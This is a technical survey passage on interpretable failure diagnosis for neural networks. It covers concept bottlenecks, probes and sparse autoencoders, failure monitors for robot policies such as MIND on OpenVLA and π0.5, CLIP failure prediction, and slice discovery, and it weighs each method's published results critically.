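Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, start from pixels and use human annotations in place of an object detector. People mark on a small set of game frames which patches of the image matter and which concept each shows, such as "ball" or "opponent". A separate network learns to imitate these marks and can then annotate every new frame during training, which spares people from labelling millions of nearly identical images. The agent first gives each patch a weight for its relevance and then links the relevant patches to concepts. Its training loss is

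L = L_rl + ψ L_expl,

where L_rl is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_expl measures how far the agent's marks differ from the annotations, and ψ balances the two.

After five million training steps, the agent scored about the same as an ordinary one in Pong (20.2 against 20.6) and beat it in five other games, by between 18% (Space Invaders) and 76% (Seaquest). These figures come from only five test episodes per game. In a study with 30 participants, over 70% preferred the agent's coloured concept maps to three other kinds of explanation in each of three games.

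However, such maps have the same weakness for describing failures as the importance maps in Pong. Annotators trained the agent to mark the ball, so a mark on the ball shows that the training worked, not that the agent follows the ball. According to the published equations, the action also depends only on each concept's average attention over the whole image. That average could indicate that a ball is present, but a Pong player needs to know where it is. The agent plays well, so the averages presumably carry the position in some way that the concept names don't reveal. Ji and colleagues asked participants which objects the agent focused on and which explanation they preferred, but did not ask them to predict a miss.

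### Grouping errors by the concepts behind them

An engineer with hundreds of failures cannot intervene on each one by hand. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) automates the work for image classifiers with a concept bottleneck. Its algorithm sorts the validation images that the network misclassified into groups, each of which should correspond to one failure mode.

It first looks for influential concepts. For each wrongly classified image, it sets concept *j* to 0 and then to 1, and measures how much the predicted class probabilities move. With *ŷ* for the original prediction, *ŷ*₀ and *ŷ*₁ for the predictions after the two interventions, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the concept's score is

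Tⱼ = (1 − *c*ⱼ) D(*ŷ*₀ ‖ *ŷ*) + *c*ⱼ D(*ŷ*₁ ‖ *ŷ*).

The algorithm averages the score over all errors in a class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class. The formula weights each intervention by the network's confidence and doesn't use the correct labels. If the network assigns near certainty to the wrong value of a concept, the correct value gets almost no weight, so the concept can score low.

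The algorithm then clusters the errors by their scores on the selected concepts. Two additional loss terms favour groups whose members have the same correct concept values and the same predicted ones, such as images of a 3 that the network classifies as a 2. Finally, the algorithm intervenes again to find the concepts that most affect which group an image belongs to, and uses them to describe the group.

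Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak spots. In Waterbirds, for example, most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so the exceptions are hard to classify. For each weak spot, they took the best-matching group and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to that weak spot. They compared the method with Domino, an earlier one that describes groups of errors using a separate image-and-text model. The number of groups each method formed is in brackets.

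| Precision in the top ten, jointly trained bottleneck | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 (10) | 0.62 (4) |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 (8) | 0.64 (7) |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 (10) | 0.86 (5) |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 1.00 (15) | 0.41 (4) |

Some of this lead probably comes from the set-up. More groups mean more chances of a good match. CB-SLICE also sorts only the errors, which the researchers consider a likely reason for its advantage. In Waterbirds, the published accuracies imply about 95 errors among 3,696 images. Waterbirds on land make up around 17% of those errors but only 1% of all images, so they are much easier to find among the errors.

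The descriptions are more informative than the scores because they show whether the network identified each concept correctly. In some groups, the network misidentified a concept. One such group contains landbirds that it classified as waterbirds after wrongly scoring them as "medium size", a label that applies to waterbirds 94% of the time. The water in the background doesn't fully explain these errors, since the network correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water.

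In other groups, the network identified all the listed concepts correctly and still gave the wrong answer. In the digit task, 90% of the training images with two 1s had red digits. When the digits were not red, the network recognised both 1s but never gave the correct sum, 2. This is the same kind of error as the car's at the green light. The decision part had been trained on each concept, but on too few examples of the combination. The researchers judged these descriptions by inspecting examples and did not measure how often a description led to a successful repair.

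### Bottlenecks in language models

Text has no ready-made list of concepts like the clinical features of a knee. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class of text, which produced 208 for film reviews and 476 for a dataset of encyclopedia entries. A small model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, and a language model with a bottleneck learned to reproduce those scores. A final linear layer classified the text from the reproduced scores. The researchers also built a version that generates text.

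Scoring the concepts automatically by similarity took about 1.6 hours for all 560,000 encyclopedia texts, whereas having a language model check every concept in every text would take over 266 million queries. The similarity scores are rough, so Sun and colleagues correct them by setting a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a class other than the text's own. This raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary model.

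The correction makes the concepts less useful for describing failures. If a negative review praises the acting, the correction sets the training label for "great acting" to zero, because that concept belongs to the positive class. The network then learns to score the concept partly by whether the whole review is positive. When it misclassifies a review, an engineer can no longer reliably tell whether it scored the acting wrongly or drew the wrong conclusion from correct concept scores.

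Later work places concepts in other parts of the model. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts a layer into an already trained language model and derives a direction for each concept from the model's own representation of the concept's name, definition or related texts. A user could then weaken a concept such as "politics" in a credit decision. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) spreads concept stages across the model's layers and notes that many earlier methods have only one such stage, near the output, or rely on concept lists proposed by a language model.

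*Chat-CBM* (2025) classifies images by having an unmodified language model decide from concepts expressed in words. On one of its datasets, ordinary bottlenecks classified well, but correcting their concepts had little effect, which the researchers attribute to leakage. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the interventions in the driving example would work.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the most ambitious attempt so far, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, building in concepts from the start, and used an automated pipeline to label the text. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that the approach can scale to a general-purpose language model. Describing a coding agent's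 failures would still require another kind of concept, such as "the plan matches the request", that applies to many steps rather than a single passage.

### What the bottleneck costs

The most obvious burden is labelling. The bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used has 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, or about 1.3 million labels. Many were unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its members had. That is good enough for training, but it makes diagnosing individual errors less reliable. If a crow's wings look grey in one photograph, they are still labelled black, and a model that correctly identifies them as grey is marked wrong.

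Good concepts can partly repay this cost by reducing the amount of other data. On X-rays, a sequentially trained bottleneck needed about a quarter of the images to match an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simple linear case with *k* concepts and *d* input values, where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and the output. With plenty of data, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to that of an ordinary model is at most

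((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and concepts a tenth as noisy as the output, the ratio is 0.1. The calculation assumes that the output depends on the input only through the listed concepts, which a designer can't be sure of.

Bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than ordinary networks on X-rays but less accurate on birds, where the error rate rose from 17.5% to 19.9% with joint training and to about 24% with the other two schemes. Averages can hide larger losses in some groups. The appendix to Konforti and colleagues' paper gives accuracies for the rare groups that their method is meant to find.

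| Accuracy in rare groups | Ordinary network | Sequential bottleneck | Joint bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

In the common groups of the same datasets, the loss was never more than 4 percentage points. Some rare groups have only about 50 test images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern appears in all three datasets. Many of the failures that the method describes would therefore not have occurred with the ordinary network.

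A bottleneck can also protect against shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues moved each bird species to a new kind of background after training, the error rate was 62.7% for an ordinary network and 48.2% for a joint bottleneck. Their concepts described only the birds, while Konforti and colleagues added concepts for the background to their Waterbirds vocabulary. This may be why the bottleneck helped in Koh's test and hurt in Konforti's. Designers therefore face a dilemma over whether to include concepts that an agent could use as shortcuts. In Pong, including the opponent's paddle in the vocabulary let the agent take the shortcut, but nobody would have seen the shortcut in the tree without it.

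Most agents in use were not built to decide through named concepts. OpenVLA and π0.5 have no layer of them, and the makers of the language models behind today's coding agents have not disclosed one. Retraining such an agent with a bottleneck creates a different policy, and the table of rare groups shows how much its failures can differ from the original's. The alternative is to keep the original network and look for the concepts in its activations. When Koh and colleagues did this with an ordinary bird classifier, simple linear classifiers applied to its activations got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for the bottleneck models.

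## Reading concepts from a policy's internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one concept from a network's activations. Koh and colleagues applied probes to an ordinary bird-classification network. It is much harder to show that a concept found this way affects what a policy does.

### Probes and concept vectors

To train a probe for "the bowl is grasped", a researcher records the activation *h* of one layer on many frames and labels each frame according to whether the bowl is grasped. The probe weights the coordinates, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability,

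P(concept | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to the labels. The probe gives a probability of exactly 50% to activations on a flat boundary. The vector *w* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the side where the probability that the bowl is grasped is above 50%. Scaling *w* to length 1 gives a concept activation vector, *v*.

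With *v*, a researcher can estimate how the output would change if the activation moved a little further towards the concept. Let *f*(*h*) be the output of interest, such as the strength of the command to close the gripper, computed from *h* by the remaining layers. The sensitivity to the concept is

S(*h*) = ∇*f*(*h*) · *v*,

and the concept's score is the share of test inputs for which S is positive.

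*Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) adapts the score to robots, whose outputs are often continuous movements. The user defines the behaviour to explain as a set of conditions, such as the arm moving right and down while the gripper is open, and supplies example images for each concept. Because different boundaries may separate the images equally well, the method estimates a distribution of vectors and reports the mean and spread of the score. Sagar and colleagues advise users to reject an explanation if the probe is inaccurate and to be wary of one with a wide spread. However, the spread can be narrow even when the examples are badly chosen. If the arm is raised in every image of a grasped bowl, the method may find a very precise vector for raised arms instead of grasped bowls.

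### Why a readable concept may be unused

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is high when the bowl is red, and only the second affects the gripper, with *f*(*h*) = 3*h*₂. A probe can read the colour perfectly from the first coordinate, which gives *v* = (1, 0). But the gradient of *f* is (0, 3), so S is zero and the colour has no effect on the gripper. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in the robot policies they tested, which went for the old object even though probes could read the new object's name.

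A high concept score can mislead too. In this small network the gradient is the same for every input, so almost any random direction scores exactly 0 or 1. The score also depends only on the sign of S, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

Probing studies therefore need controls. Ahmed and colleagues ran five kinds of control for MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), their system for detecting and describing robot failures. They tested OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA. In the last two, a backbone processes images and words, and an "action expert" produces the movements.

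| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Would any direction match the concept as well? | On a two-armed lifting task, random directions matched 14 of 74 concepts and MIND's features matched at least 37 |
| Shuffled labels | How many matches arise by chance? | None on LingBot-VLA or the physical robot |
| Untrained network | Did training put the concept there? | On the robot, probes on π0.5's backbone had a median AUROC of 0.998 after training and 0.87 before |
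| Held-out episodes | Does the match depend on particular scenes? | On OpenVLA, dozens of features in each set of tasks kept their names from unseen starting positions |
| Interventions | Does the output respond? | On OpenVLA, setting one feature moved the arm as named for 12 of 14 motion concepts |

Probe accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because even the untrained network's backbone receives the camera image and the robot's joint positions, and a probe can infer a good deal from those. In the action expert, which is further from the input, the probe on the untrained network scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

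Interventions provide the strongest evidence of the five, but they can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edited direction had two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changed by a route the network had not been using. The opposite error occurs when a network has a backup route, because deleting a feature it uses may then leave the output unchanged.

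### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels and looks for directions from which it can rebuild the activations. For an activation *x*, it computes a strength αᵢ ≥ 0 for each of *m* learned directions *u*ᵢ and forms the reconstruction

x̂ = *b* + Σᵢ αᵢ *u*ᵢ.

Training minimises

L = ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or strong features at once. If a grasped bowl always adds the same direction to the activation, the autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one feature instead of several, which lowers the second term. MIND's version for OpenVLA has 4,096 coordinates per activation and 16,384 features, of which only about 50 are active at once. On one set of tasks, the features leave about a fifth of the activations' variance unexplained.

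The loss has no term for human concepts, so one concept may be split over several features, or a feature may track a concept except in arbitrary cases where another feature fires instead. *DECODE* (2026) describes the second problem by its usual name, feature absorption. For example, a feature for "object grasped" might stay inactive whenever a more specific feature for "bowl grasped" is active.

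A good reconstruction can also omit something the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activation with its reconstruction while the robot was running. OpenVLA normally completed 68% of its tasks. Its success rate fell to zero at one middle layer, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, and to 35% at the last layer. π0.5 stayed above 95% at every layer tested. They attribute the difference to how the two policies produce movements. OpenVLA picks each movement value from 256 options, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one, and it then often stalls.

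### From an activation to a written diagnosis

MIND begins with a fixed list of concepts. State concepts, such as "bowl grasped", describe the scene, while decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next", describe the coming movement. A simulator labels every frame with these concepts. MIND's autoencoder processes the vector for each image patch, word and movement value separately. Ahmed and colleagues think keeping the vectors separate matters because an earlier analysis by Swann and colleagues averaged them and classed fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features as general, with the rest tied to particular scenes or episodes.

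A feature fires when its strength passes a set level. To receive a concept as its name, it must meet three conditions:

- the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires (precision);
- the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (recall);
- it has fired at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the feature's name. That concept must then meet the same thresholds on held-out episodes. The feature must also fire in at least five of those episodes, and no single episode may account for more than half of the firings.

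The precision threshold is much higher than the recall threshold. Suppose "bowl grasped" is true in 2,000 cases and a feature fires in 110, of which 100 show a grasped bowl. Its precision is 91% and its recall is 5%, which meets both thresholds, so the feature is labeled "bowl grasped". The bowl is very probably grasped when the feature fires, but we learn almost nothing when it doesn't, because it fails to fire in 95% of grasps.

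A monitor then follows the named features during a run. For each one it records whether the feature is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. Without this history, the AUROC on two sets of OpenVLA tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.81 and from 0.92 to 0.79. The monitor combines all these numbers, *z*, into a linear score, *s* = *w* · *z* + *w*₀, with weights learned from successful and failed runs. It sounds an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

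Because the score is linear, its distance from the average score s̄ of successful frames splits exactly into one part per number,

*s* − s̄ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*z*ⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where z̄ⱼ is the average of that number over successful frames. Adding up the parts that belong to the same concept gives the concept's contribution to the alarm. Take a run in which the gripper is about to close above the table, short of the bowl, with invented values for the share of recent frames in which each feature was active.

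| Named feature | Successful frames | This run | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.0 | +1.00 |
| Bowl grasped | 0.45 | 0.00 | −2.0 | +0.90 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0.40 | 0.00 | −1.5 | +0.60 |
| Arm moving down | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Total | | | | +2.55 |

The largest contributions come from a decision to close the gripper and from the absence of a grasp. A language model turns this record into a short note, which would report that the policy decided to close the gripper while the feature for nearness to the bowl was still off. Ahmed and colleagues call this an early closure decision and distinguish it from misjudging the bowl's position.

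The split is exact, but it explains the monitor's score, not the policy's choice of movement. Another drawback comes from comparing with an average successful frame. Every run begins with the bowl not yet grasped, so "bowl grasped" contributes +0.90 early even in a good run. To compensate, the language model is given the concepts that a successful run would already show by that step.

In a real OpenVLA run, the alarm came at step 66, which was 32 steps after the simulator marked the start of the failure. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here. Their inactivity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show an engineer what went wrong.

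### Good alarms, weak diagnoses

Ahmed and colleagues trained a second monitor on the full activation to measure how much using named concepts reduces accuracy. The percentages are the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, full activation | AUROC, named features | False alarms, full | False alarms, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
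| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% | 2% |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% | 3% |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

Restricting the monitor to named features reduces accuracy little, if at all. On simulated π0.5, the restricted monitor had half the false alarms, caught 99% of failures instead of 95%, and raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. That test had only 88 successful runs, so the halving amounts to about three false alarms instead of five. The most accurate monitor, which scored 0.991, is also tree-based, so the linear split that gives an exact explanation does not apply to it.

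The interventions on OpenVLA were convincing. Each held one named feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot was running. For 12 of the 14 motion concepts, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. For the other two, both for moving down, the share rose from about a third to 68% and 54%. Setting random directions in the activations or other features just as strongly never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points.

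On π0.5 the same procedure pushed the arm the wrong way. Setting the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Setting a feature that mostly fired before other movements, and had failed the naming test for −x, raised the share to 100% and ruined the task. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the names are still correct, because probes trained with labels also point against the gradient of the action. This defence is reasonable if the name is read as a prediction that the arm is about to move along +x when the feature fires. But anyone who read the name as a cause and strengthened the feature to correct the robot would make its behaviour worse.

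Results on the physical robot were much weaker. Both monitors' AUROCs had confidence intervals that included 0.5, the level of guessing. One task had 11 failures and 8 successes, and the other had 14 and 8. The best of several variants fixed in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70, but choosing the best after seeing the results somewhat inflates those figures. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contain little failure to detect. When the researchers cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of runs, the AUROC stayed at 0.86 or above, which supports early stopping, rather than too few attempts, as the explanation for the weaker results.

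The written diagnoses are the least successful part. Compared with the simulator's record, the notes gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures: 2 of 19 on Spatial, 9 of 14 on Object and 4 of 15 on Goal. On Spatial, the monitor separated failures from successes perfectly but was almost always wrong about the type of failure. A mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model added no accuracy. The model read the record mostly correctly, with 85% to 89% of its answers about grasping, holding, placing and moving matching it. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the vocabulary, which lacks the task stages that would distinguish some failures. On the physical robot, the notes were right for 3 of 8 failures with the pot and lid and 4 of 10 with the cups. They also identified at most 2 of the 8 successful cup attempts as normal.

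### Warnings while a run can still be saved

MIND counts its delays from the start of a failure, when it may already be too late to act. Rogers, Lin and Brown (*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, 2026) instead measure warnings against a point of no return. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten household tasks and trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the average activation over the last 40 steps. The AUROC was 0.81 with sparse features and 0.80 with raw activations.

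The simulator was restored to saved moments in failed runs, and the policy continued four times from each, with some randomness in its movements. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment such that no continuation from it or any later tested moment succeeded. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for sparse features and 0.65 for raw activations, with widely overlapping intervals. The alarm threshold determines how many of the warnings before that point are useful.

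| Alarm threshold (predicted chance of failure) | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

These runs failed about half the time. If a more reliable robot failed in 50 of 1,000 runs and the rates for the middle threshold stayed the same, an operator would get about 240 false alarms and 28 useful ones.

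Much of the classifier's success may also come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs when putting a book in a caddy, but in only 12% when putting two moka pots on a stove. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of 0.70. The classifier scored about the same in the first 80 steps (0.68) and before the point of no return. Rogers and colleagues compare the classifier with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome at each step, which doesn't rule out this explanation.

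They then looked for single features linked to the outcome by counting the successes among the 30 runs in which each feature was most active. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 runs failed, and these failures came from four different tasks. On inspection, the feature was active when the robot had almost stopped moving near the object it was meant to pick up. Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30 runs, but all those runs came from the moka-pot task, where 30 runs chosen at random would include about 26 failures anyway.

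A vision-language model wrote a description of what happened as each feature became active. A judge model then tried to identify, from the description alone, which held-out clips had the feature active. Across 12 feature-task pairs, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the judge received another feature's description.

| Feature | Generated description, shortened | Own description | Another feature's description |
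|---|---|---|---|
| 467 | Gripper hovers near the pot's handle without moving the pot | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 480 | Arm moves towards the pot's handle, not holding the pot | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 132 | Placing the book in the caddy and letting go | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 850 | Open gripper approaches the middle pot, not yet grasped | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The description of feature 850 did worse than guessing. The description of feature 132 was accurate but barely specific, because other features in the task involved similar movements. With about 24 clips per pair, each score could be off by 0.2 in either direction. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

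A description can score high here by fitting its feature, even if it doesn't describe a failure. Of the six descriptions written for failure-related features, the model itself classed three as ordinary progress, one as unclear and only two as early signs of trouble. The researchers call the features markers of an outcome, not causes of it. They also took the activations from the network's first layer, so the features may reflect what is visible in the scene more than any decision. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly sorts features into "hallucination features" and "success features" by the outcomes they accompany. Such labels can guide a repair, but they don't describe what an overseer should look for in a new scene.

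### When a predictor is no longer a description

Image classifiers make it easier to compare a readable failure predictor with an accurate one. CLIP, an image-text model, classifies an image by finding the category name that matches it best. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) also measure how well the image matches named concepts for each category. They use the ranking of these matches to judge whether CLIP is likely to be wrong, and anyone who doubts a warning can look at the ranking. They report that their method lowers the false-positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and by 9.0% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

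In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) replace the fixed concepts with 49,152 features from a sparse autoencoder. For each image, they feed the 300 most active features into a five-layer neural network, which predicts whether CLIP is right or has failed on an ordinary, corrupted or deliberately manipulated image. They train the autoencoder first, then the five-layer network, then both together on labelled failures. The table also includes SuperMentor, which predicts failures without concepts.

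| AUROC for spotting an error | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked concepts (better of two versions) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.605 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

The gap between FailSAE and the ranked concepts exists partly because FailSAE learned from labelled examples of the kinds of failure in the test, while the ranking follows a fixed rule. On ImageNet, a version without sparse features scored 0.646, and adding them raised this to 0.702. The last training stage, which trained everything together on the failures, raised it to 0.814. This stage reshaped the features to predict failure and accounted for two-thirds of the improvement.

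The five-layer network can flag an image for an overseer, but it isn't a description, because nobody could read it to find out which images to expect trouble with. In a linear score, each feature has a fixed weight, so a person can say what its presence adds. In the network, the effect of one feature depends on the other 299, and the set of 300 changes from image to image. Most features also lack a clear meaning. When the researchers inspected the 5% of features with the highest average activity, the images that activated a feature most strongly shared a recognisable class concept in 25.5% of cases.

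Ma and colleagues extract one readable pattern. Of the 1,000 features most often active, 703 were specific to particular classes when CLIP was right, but only 586 were when it failed on ordinary images. The rest were ambiguous or related to style. This suggests a short, plausible rule, that CLIP fails when fewer class-specific features are active, but an overseer can't check it by looking at a photograph. It might be better to use such a network to find likely failures, then have someone derive from them a short rule in concepts an overseer can check. They would have to measure that rule's precision and recall separately, because the network's AUROC would not apply to it.

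### How far to trust a feature's name

Sparse features usually get their labels from a language model that looks at the inputs where each feature is active. The usual test asks a second model to predict from the label when the feature will fire. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to autoencoders with important parts held at or near random values throughout training. These scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). A feature can evidently have a good label without matching anything the network learned as a unit.

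The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth kind recovered 43%. Missing the rare directions is a worry for describing failures, because the conditions under which a good policy fails are likely to be rare.

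These results come from language models and artificial data, and MIND's naming test is stricter than the usual one because it uses simulator labels and held-out episodes. Its controls include random directions and an untrained policy. A partly random autoencoder trained on the real policy would be a valuable addition. Interventions on robots also suggest that such comparisons are needed. When Jin and colleagues amplified individual features in π0.5, two of them made the robot lift a bowl several centimetres higher, and one of those two had been picked at random.

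Some of the standard benchmarks are unreliable as well. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from a widely used suite and recommended abandoning two. At one setting, both gave worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. The labelling test was much steadier, and a difference above about 0.016 between two runs is unlikely to be noise. The gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found is therefore probably real, but it is small for a comparison between learned and partly random features.

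Features also vary with the random starting point of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that reappear across different starting points get labels that score clearly better. The labels of unstable features mention a "substring" in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, whose labels more often concern phrases. In MIND, two autoencoders trained on OpenVLA from different starting points shared 81% to 83% of their named features, but only 73% of the shared features had the same name in both. Retraining the autoencoder alone could therefore change a diagnosis.

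Even a feature with a good label may fail to activate when its concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features with good labels, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine ones. Features in larger autoencoders activated less reliably on average. The study excluded rare features and those that depend on long passages, so the problem may be more common than these numbers suggest.

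This makes claims that a concept was absent the least certain part of a robot diagnosis. When the features named for grasping stay off, MIND's notes may state that the policy never represented the bowl as grasped. But a feature needs to fire in only 5% of grasps to be given that name, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as missing information. On the physical robot's cup task, named features in the backbone covered only five state concepts, while a linear probe could read every concept tested, with a median AUROC of 0.992. Before concluding that a policy did not represent a concept, an engineer should run a probe for it on the failed run.

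## Grouping failed images and describing each group in words

Most of the methods so far need a list of concepts and examples labelled with them. An engineer who has only a trained model and a folder of images can instead group the images the model gets wrong by how similar they look, then find a sentence that describes each group.

### Images and sentences in one space

An embedding is a vector that a neural network assigns to an input so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Its training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. With *e*_I for the image's vector and *e*_T for the text's, their similarity is

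sim(*I*, *T*) = (*e*_I · *e*_T) / (‖*e*_I‖ ‖*e*_T‖).

An engineer can therefore check how well "a road at night" matches a photograph without training a detector for night.

A slice is a set of examples that share a concept a person can understand, such as stop signs in snow. An error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse than on the data as a whole. *LADDER* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that makes more errors on patients with a collapsed lung if they have no chest tube. Slice discovery is the search for error slices when nobody has labelled the concepts. Engineers can use the slices they find to repair the model or to teach users where not to rely on it.

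### An algorithm in five steps

In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a simple method that needs a trained model, a set of images and a long list of candidate sentences. For street scenes, they wrote 148 sentences themselves, such as "An image taken at night".

1. Split the images into easy and hard ones by how confident the model is. Leave out those close to the average. If the correct answers are known, use the model's actual performance instead.
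2. Embed the images, then cluster the easy and the hard ones separately, into 15 groups each for a large dataset. The average embedding of a group is its prototype.
3. Compute the similarity of every sentence to every prototype, and pair each hard group with the nearest easy group.
4. Choose three sentences for each hard group.
5. Pool the sentences from all the hard groups.

One rule for step 4, TopS, picks the sentences closest to the hard prototype, but these may describe easy images equally well. Csurka and colleagues compare TopS with three rules that contrast the hard group with its easy neighbour. The invented similarities below show how the rules differ when each picks one sentence. As in the paper, a similarity above 0.25 counts as a match.

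| Sentence | Hard group | Nearest easy group | Difference | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on the road | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.01 | TopS |
| Water on the road | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | SetDiff |
| Taken at night | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | FPDiff |
| Mud on the road | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | PDiff |

SetDiff discards every sentence that matches the easy group, then picks the remaining sentence closest to the hard group. PDiff picks the sentence with the largest difference in match between the two groups, which here is the one about mud, even though it hardly matches the hard group. FPDiff also picks the largest difference, but only among sentences that match the hard group.

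A sentence counts as a correct failure description if the model's average performance on the images it fits, ω_s, is clearly below the average on all images, ω_avg:

ω_s < ω_avg − β.

The severity threshold β is 0.2 standard deviations of the performance across images. A user who cares only about severe failures can raise it. Csurka and colleagues then calculate four scores:

- The average hardness ratio is the share of a hard group's chosen sentences that pass this test, averaged over the groups.
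- The average coverage ratio is the share of a hard group's images that its sentences fit, averaged in the same way.
- The true positive rate is the share of all passing sentences in the list that the method chose.
- The Jaccard index divides the number of correct choices by the number of sentences that pass, that the method chose, or both. Wrong choices lower it.

The hardness ratio resembles precision, but it counts sentences instead of images. It can be perfect even if the model succeeds on most of the images that each sentence fits. The scores are also rough, because an image usually counts as fitting a sentence only if two vision-language models both classify it as a match. On manually labelled images, this procedure was 83% accurate but missed 62% of the true matches.

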